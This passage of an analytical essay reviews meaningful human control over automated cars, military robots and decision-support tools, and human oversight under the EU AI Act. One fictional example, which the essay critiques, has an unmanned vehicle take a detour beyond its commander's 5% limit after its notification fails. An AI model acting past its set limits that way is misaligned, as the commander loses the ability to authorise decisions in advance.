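The arrow means that the reasons in the car's software should come as close as possible to human reasons. The letter *b* is a safety buffer for any remaining difference, such as extra time for a handover or a request that the driver confirm an action. The expression cannot be used for calculation, because reasons have no unit and seconds of handover time cannot be added to them. It works better as a reminder to allow for error. A time buffer helps only if the car detects the problem early. At 100 km/h, the car would have to detect it more than 700 metres ahead to give the slowest driver in the takeover study enough time.

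Control can improve in two ways. In "implicit proximal updating", a driver or a car learns on the road, for example by keeping a greater distance after a near miss. In "explicit distal updating", people outside the car deliberately change it through new software, a recall or a law, or they train the driver. Calvert and colleagues put most of their hope in deliberate changes, which designers and governments have the power to make.

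### Passenger Play and driver training

The main example is Passenger Play, a Tesla feature for playing video games on the car's central screen. Tesla used to disable games while its cars were moving, but allowed them from the end of 2020. The company said that only passengers should play, but nothing stopped drivers from playing while the car steered itself, and some did. In late 2021 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars. Within about a week, Tesla issued an update that locked the feature while the car was moving.

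This explicit distal update came about indirectly. Drivers' behaviour caused a media outcry, the regulator reacted, and then the designers did. Mercedes-Benz acted more directly the same year when it discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet content while moving. It reported itself to the regulator and recalled the cars. The framework is useful here because it shows who corrected each fault and who could have done so earlier.

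Calvert and colleagues note that locking the games does not make supervision less dull. Crash reports from China fit this concern. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* reports that distraction was a factor in 28.7% of media-reported crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. This does not prove that automation caused the distraction, because journalists choose which crashes to cover and may ask more about the driver's attention when the car was partly automated.

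Calvert and colleagues also suggest that a distracted driver who had a near miss may have learned from it, which would increase control. This seems optimistic, because most distracted journeys end safely, and drivers learn from those that they can drive distracted without consequences.

Training is a more promising remedy. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment in which Shaw and colleagues (2020) gave one group of drivers only an operating manual and another group training specific to automated vehicles. The drivers with only the manual took almost ten times as long to give driving their full attention when they needed to. Calvert and colleagues do not give the times in seconds, and the ratio means little without them. Training can correct false beliefs about what a car can do, but it may not prevent boredom. Beckers and colleagues note that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise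 an autopilot for long periods.

The framework sorts causes and remedies well, but Calvert and colleagues do not measure how much control anyone has or test whether cars designed with the framework crash less. They apply it to changes that companies had already made without it. They also want governments to require checks for meaningful human control. Their evidence shows gaps in control, but it does not show that the framework would close them.

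### Liability and the missing driver

The handbook's legal chapter on mobility is by Contissa (2024), in *Legal and governance perspectives on meaningful human control*. Contissa starts with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including its recent amendments on automation, and the AI Act as then proposed. The chapter then examines how people and technology divide the tasks of driving, uses this division to analyse who is liable, and proposes legal and technical measures for the problems that result. Analysing liability by task is sensible because it considers what people do rather than a label such as "driver". The approach is weak where someone is formally assigned a task they cannot perform, such as constant vigilance.

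The 1968 Vienna Convention defines control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci et al., *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, 2022). Some newer laws drop this requirement. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, allows authorised vehicles to use roads in Great Britain even when no natural person is controlling them (Mayer Brown, *The Road Ahead*, 2024).

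Driverless services have produced far more evidence since the handbook was published. Calvert and colleagues relied on data from Google's cars, which had three police-reportable crashes in about 2.2 million kilometres between 2009 and 2015. That was a third of the human rate in the same area, but three crashes are too few to prove much. By September 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had reported 271 million miles without a driver, almost two hundred times that distance. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The two figures imply that its cars were still involved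 in about 185 injury crashes.

Other evidence supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Robotaxis are newer than many of the cars in the comparison, but this seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the latest generation of cars.

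Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by city. Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* that it is widest in Phoenix, while Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026) warns in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do.

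A low crash rate shows that a car responds well to one important reason, safety, but not that it responds to others, such as the need to let a fire engine through, or that anyone meets the tracing condition.

### Who answers for a driverless car?

Passengers do not meet the tracing condition, because they need no knowledge of the car and have no part in running it. Calvert and colleagues suggest that a designer or a control centre employee could meet it instead. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expected remote supervisors to monitor some driverless vehicles.

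A remote supervisor who suddenly has to step in faces the same takeover problem as a driver, with the added disadvantage of not being in the car. An engineer may understand one component very well but have no say over where the cars operate. The best candidate for meeting the tracing condition is probably a manager who knows from tests and crash data where the cars fail, and has the authority to keep them off the road there. The condition does not require an explanation of every manoeuvre, so such a manager could meet it even if nobody fully understands the software. But a company could give someone this title without the knowledge or authority, and that person would have no more control than a distracted driver.

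This matters more as cars learn more of their driving. Calvert and colleagues wrote that full motion control through self-learning was "still very far off", but research has since moved quickly. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) is about systems that learn to drive in an unfamiliar city without examples from human drivers there. Such learning also makes the chapter's two kinds of updating harder to tell apart. If a company trains its software on driving data from a whole fleet and then sends out an update, the change is deliberate and comes from outside the car, but it is also learned, and the designers may not know exactly what has changed.

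*CARE Drive* (2026) offers a way to test vision-language models, which process images and text together, for tracking. When a car's software has separate modules, engineers can write human reasons into the module that chooses a path, but this is harder with vision-language models. The method therefore presents explicit human reasons to a model and checks whether its decisions change systematically. This is close to the original idea of tracking, but a model that responds to a reason stated in a test might still fail to respond to it in traffic, where nobody states it.

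### Attempts to measure control

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with eleven invited experts from universities, industry and government. The participants broadly agreed that drivers of cars at automation levels 2 and 3 often lack meaningful control, and that some do not know which mode their car is in. They proposed assessing drivers regularly after their first driving test, and issuing safety certificates for each software update as well as for the car itself. They also expected automated cars to cause new types of accident, and doubted that the public would accept these even if the total number of accidents fell. A workshop of this size cannot show how common these problems are, but the proposal on certificates addresses a real weakness, since a remote update can change how a car behaves.

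Drivers' sense of safety is not enough to certify that a vehicle is under meaningful human control. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched for passages about steering, braking and accelerating, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had failed to do so in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to intervene, including one who kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. The study covers only drivers' proximal reasons (their immediate intentions), so it cannot show whether the cars respected the interests of cyclists or pedestrians.

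In a doctoral thesis at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) includes the reasons of other road users. Suppose a car is stuck behind a cyclist. The passenger wants to go faster, the cyclist wants space, and the traffic rules may forbid crossing the centre line. Suryana adds a supervisory layer to the car's existing planning software. The layer scores each possible path by how well it serves each person's reasons, then selects one based on the combined scores and the balance between the people. This makes the trade-off visible, so others can criticise it. However, the method is open to Kozlovski's objection that some reasons have no common unit. Suryana also found, in interviews with experts, that the relevant reasons depend on context and do not act as fixed values.

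The thesis also tests what driving data can show about control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment that compares two ways of sharing control between driver and car, using behavioural measurements, questionnaires and drivers' comments. Suryana concludes that behavioural measurements can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Two drivers may brake at the same moment even though only one of them understands the system and feels responsible for it. A regulator checking the tracing condition would therefore have to ask drivers, or the company's staff if the car is driverless, what they know and what they think their duties are.

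## Human control in military teams and decision support

Soldiers and doctors can face the same problem as a driver who must take over at short notice, but they can often settle more of a decision beforehand. Chapter 13, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. People who decide in advance have time to think but have to guess at the circumstances. Once the problem arises, they know more, if the information reaches them, but may have only seconds to decide.

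Armed forces want autonomous machines for situations where the radio link fails, events move too fast, or there are too many machines for people to steer. These conditions also make real-time control difficult, so people have to exercise more of their control in advance.

### Who makes the decision?

Van Diggelen and colleagues define meaningful human control as a condition in which people, not machines, make every moral decision. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy. People must also have the time and information to decide. Otherwise they become a "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for people who take the blame for a badly designed system.

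Machines may still carry out moral decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo does only this, because people choose its target before launch. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound signature, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary, and leave it to experts to judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

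That test works for the torpedo, whose crew picked a particular target, and for the vessel, whose software must determine each time what counts as a threat. The mine is a harder case. It has almost nothing to interpret, but its programmers decided only which sound should set it off, without considering whether the ship that arrives three weeks later might be carrying prisoners or trying to surrender. A machine can therefore have no freedom of interpretation and still kill in circumstances that nobody has judged. We also need to ask whether people could foresee the circumstances well enough for their decision to cover them. Van Diggelen and colleagues include this question among their proposed measures of control, but not in the rule itself.

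### Taking over or setting limits

A team design pattern is a reusable way of dividing work between people and machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate two such patterns with a surveillance drone that searches an area at low altitude. In the first, a person monitors the drone and takes over if civilians appear, weighing a thorough search against the civilians' privacy to decide whether to keep the drone low or send it higher. In the second, a person decides before the flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows this rule.

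A person who takes over can weigh the particular case, but must notice the civilians and be ready to act, like a driver taking over from an automated car. Setting limits beforehand doesn't require constant attention, but the drone must recognise civilians by itself, and it would follow the rule even when a low pass might help to find an injured child. Van Diggelen and colleagues also describe a mixed pattern, in which people set limits beforehand and can adjust the decision until the last moment. This seems best where the radio link is reliable, but without a link only the limits remain.

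Limits can also apply to where a system is used, which is a simple form of moral operational design domain. For example, the Goalkeeper naval gun can fire at incoming missiles by itself, but crews use this mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

In a case study for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, van Diggelen and colleagues asked what soldiers would want from human-robot teams. They imagined an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with abilities they expected to exist in about eight years. In the scenario, after an explosion in a block of flats in a fictional country, one team searches for victims and another covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality while walking on a treadmill, and returned a week later for a workshop on values.

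Some soldiers said control mattered but should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They wanted robots to assist while people remained responsible, and they thought human judgement was essential for deciding which victims to treat first. One practical worry was that a robot with its camera 70 cm above the ground could miss victims whom a standing person would see.

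Van Diggelen and colleagues responded with two design requirements: less communication, and better awareness of where the robot is and what it is doing. These conflict, because every report from an unseen robot takes some attention. The study does not show which pattern handles this conflict best, because the researchers had not yet chosen one for the teams. The researchers recorded what eight soldiers felt and valued, which is useful early in a design but is not evidence that the soldiers could have prevented a mistake.

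### Directives written in advance

In the handbook's fifth chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) takes prior control further. Devitt is concerned with machines that act faster than people can follow, so slowly that people stop paying attention, or in such numbers that nobody can watch them all. Before using such machines, a commander would rehearse with them in simulations that slow down a cyber defence system or speed up a long undersea patrol. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive" describing the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions and missions for which it is authorised, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the machine must keep.

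The control directive is modeled on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they can no longer decide for themselves. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with doctors over time. By the same reasoning, a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not take moral responsibility for a control directive.

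Devitt admits that care directives have a weak record. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much of the evidence does not link them to better outcomes. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is hard to discuss every possibility in advance. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind.

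This reply is only partly convincing. Care directives often fail because circumstances change, and in war an enemy is trying to change them. In a hospital, a relative or doctor interprets the directive in light of what has happened, but nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. Patients also have authority over their own bodies, whereas a commander's signature does not give a machine the right to harm other people. The directive is more useful as a record of what the commander knew and decided, which would help to establish the tracing condition. Devitt presents it as an untested proposal and does not claim that any particular weapon is justified.

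### From control to command

Devitt prefers the word "command" because commanders can be responsible without constantly intervening. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, want "command" to replace "control" altogether. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Devitt's directive authorises a set of bounded actions, while Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine choose actions within the commander's intent and delegate parts of the mission to other machines.

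In their fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but the message fails, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves this.

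Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative. By van Diggelen and colleagues' rule, however, the vehicle made a moral decision, because it accepted a longer delay for a wounded person to reduce the risk of detection. It may have responded well to the commander's more distal reasons, which were to save the soldier and stay hidden. The commander's control depends on whether they knew beforehand that the vehicle would treat the 5% limit as flexible if the link failed. An order that covered the loss of communications would have settled this.

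The case for replacing the word "control" is weak because Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Neither Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory nor prior control requires this. Hepworth and colleagues also argue that there is no real responsibility gap, since a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. But a chain of command shows only who gave the orders, not whether each person had enough knowledge and ability to be fairly held responsible for the result.

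### Automation bias

A decision-support system recommends a decision that a person accepts or rejects, so real-time control depends on how the person makes that choice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can make the choice a formality. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In the weak form, people follow the machine's output without checking easily available evidence. In the strong form, they follow it despite having seen evidence against it.

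The handbook cites a flight simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Although cockpit readings contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In another experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated computer system. When its advice was wrong, they made 65.8% more errors of commission (acting on a wrong prompt) in simple cases than students without the system, and 33.3% more errors of omission (missing something because no prompt appeared).

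Automation bias has contributed to deaths in war. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender system in Gaza. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to check the targets, the fault lies in how the system was used, not in automation bias. The distinction matters because a tool that encourages reflection cannot help someone who has no time to reflect.

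### Machines that question the user

Haselager and Mecacci's chapter on decision support proposes a "reflection machine", which questions the user's reasons for a decision. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes how one might work alongside a tool that predicts which treatment will help patients with chronic back pain. The reflection machine could point to the weakest evidence for the doctor's choice, the strongest evidence for an alternative, or a missing test that might change the recommendation.

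In their example, a 40-year-old man has back pain that spreads to his legs when he walks and eases when he rests. The tool estimates a 28% chance that surgery will help him, so the surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, which does not relieve his pain. A physiotherapist then suspects spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, and a scan confirms it. Three months after an operation, his symptoms are gone. Haselager and colleagues suggest that a reflection machine could have raised the possibility of stenosis earlier.

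The example shows why a good question can help, but it was chosen with the diagnosis already known. A machine that asked every patient's doctor about stenosis would also have caught this case, but it would have led to many unnecessary scans. Haselager and colleagues had not yet built the back-pain version, though some of them had helped build a simpler prototype. It generated questions for four simplified medical and legal cases, but that work did not show that the questions improved anyone's decisions.

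Two other chapters deal with medicine. Susanne Beck and colleagues cover the law, and Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini cover design and engineering. In earlier work on surgical robots, Ficuciello and Tamburrini proposed varying the form of human control with the robot's level of autonomy. A surgeon who guides every movement has real-time control, while a surgeon who approves a plan for the robot to stitch a wound by itself relies mainly on prior control and must be able to stop the robot if something goes wrong. It would be unfair to hold the second surgeon responsible for a sudden movement that nobody could have stopped, but reasonable to ask why they approved the plan.

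In chapter 11, *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2024) propose that people and software reflect together. Both monitor how the system is doing, analyse problems, plan changes and carry them out. They draw on shared moral principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories, and adjust these until they fit together, a process John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The person must agree to every change, and the system logs the reasons, which supports tracing.

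Their example is a tool that helps someone to negotiate fairly. Fairness might mean rewarding each side's investment, giving both sides an equal benefit, or giving more to the side in greater need. For equal benefit, the tool can mark the "egalitarian point". Let *u*₁(*a*) and *u*₂(*a*) be the two sides' benefits from a deal *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the deals that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other, the egalitarian point is the one with the largest value of

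min(*u*₁(*a*), *u*₂(*a*)).

Suppose three such deals give the two sides benefits of (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.8). The lower benefits are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, so the tool would mark the second deal.

In the example, the user is better off than the other party and wants to favour them because of their need. The other party rejects a generous offer, and the tool indicates that they seem to be bidding for equal benefit. When the two parties talk, the user realises that the offer hurt the other party's pride. The user then adds a side job for the other party to the deal, so that it serves both need and equality.

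The tool helps by revealing a disagreement about values, which the people then resolve. Because it does not calculate which kind of fairness is right, it avoids part of Kozlovski's objection that some reasons cannot be measured in a common unit. But the benefits are estimates, and negotiators may conceal what they want. Jonker and colleagues based the example on an existing negotiation tool, but the reflective version is hypothetical and they report no test with users. Someone who trusts software too much might also accept the tool's line on a graph as the definition of fairness.

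### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The final text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The original draft of the Act expected overseers to "fully understand" the system, which was unrealistic for many kinds of AI. Juliane Beck and Burri's chapter discusses the law at the draft stage.

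These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 14 would give people many of the conditions that van Diggelen and colleagues consider necessary for making a decision. But it focuses on real-time control and does not cover the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Even if the recruiter in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' example had everything Article 14 requires, the hiring software could still work against the employer's aims.

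The more serious objection is that competent people often fail to catch a system's errors even when they are free to overrule it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the result in 29 cases, but in the other 38 the experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure made such mistakes larger but not more frequent.

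Those 38 mistakes are 7% of all the estimates, but that total includes cases in which the AI was right, so the failure rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. The experts may sometimes have had good reason to doubt themselves, since deferring to the AI helped in 29 other cases. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the user feels. By that standard, a single bad outcome does not prove bias, but switching to the AI's answer did more harm than good in this experiment.

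Telling people about automation bias is therefore unlikely to be enough. Explanations of the AI's output do not reliably help either, and in some studies they increased the bias. In at least one experiment, making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors. Jovchevski and colleagues favour reflection machines and "defeaters", which are built-in signals showing evidence against a recommendation. They concede that people may learn to click through the reflection machines' questions, that too many signals could overload them, and that neither tool suits decisions that must be made in seconds.

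A provider could check whether oversight works by inserting known errors into realistic cases and counting how many the overseers correct. If the overseers miss most of the errors, the provider should restrict the system's use in advance instead of relying on them to catch its mistakes. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, but the postponement leaves time to run one.
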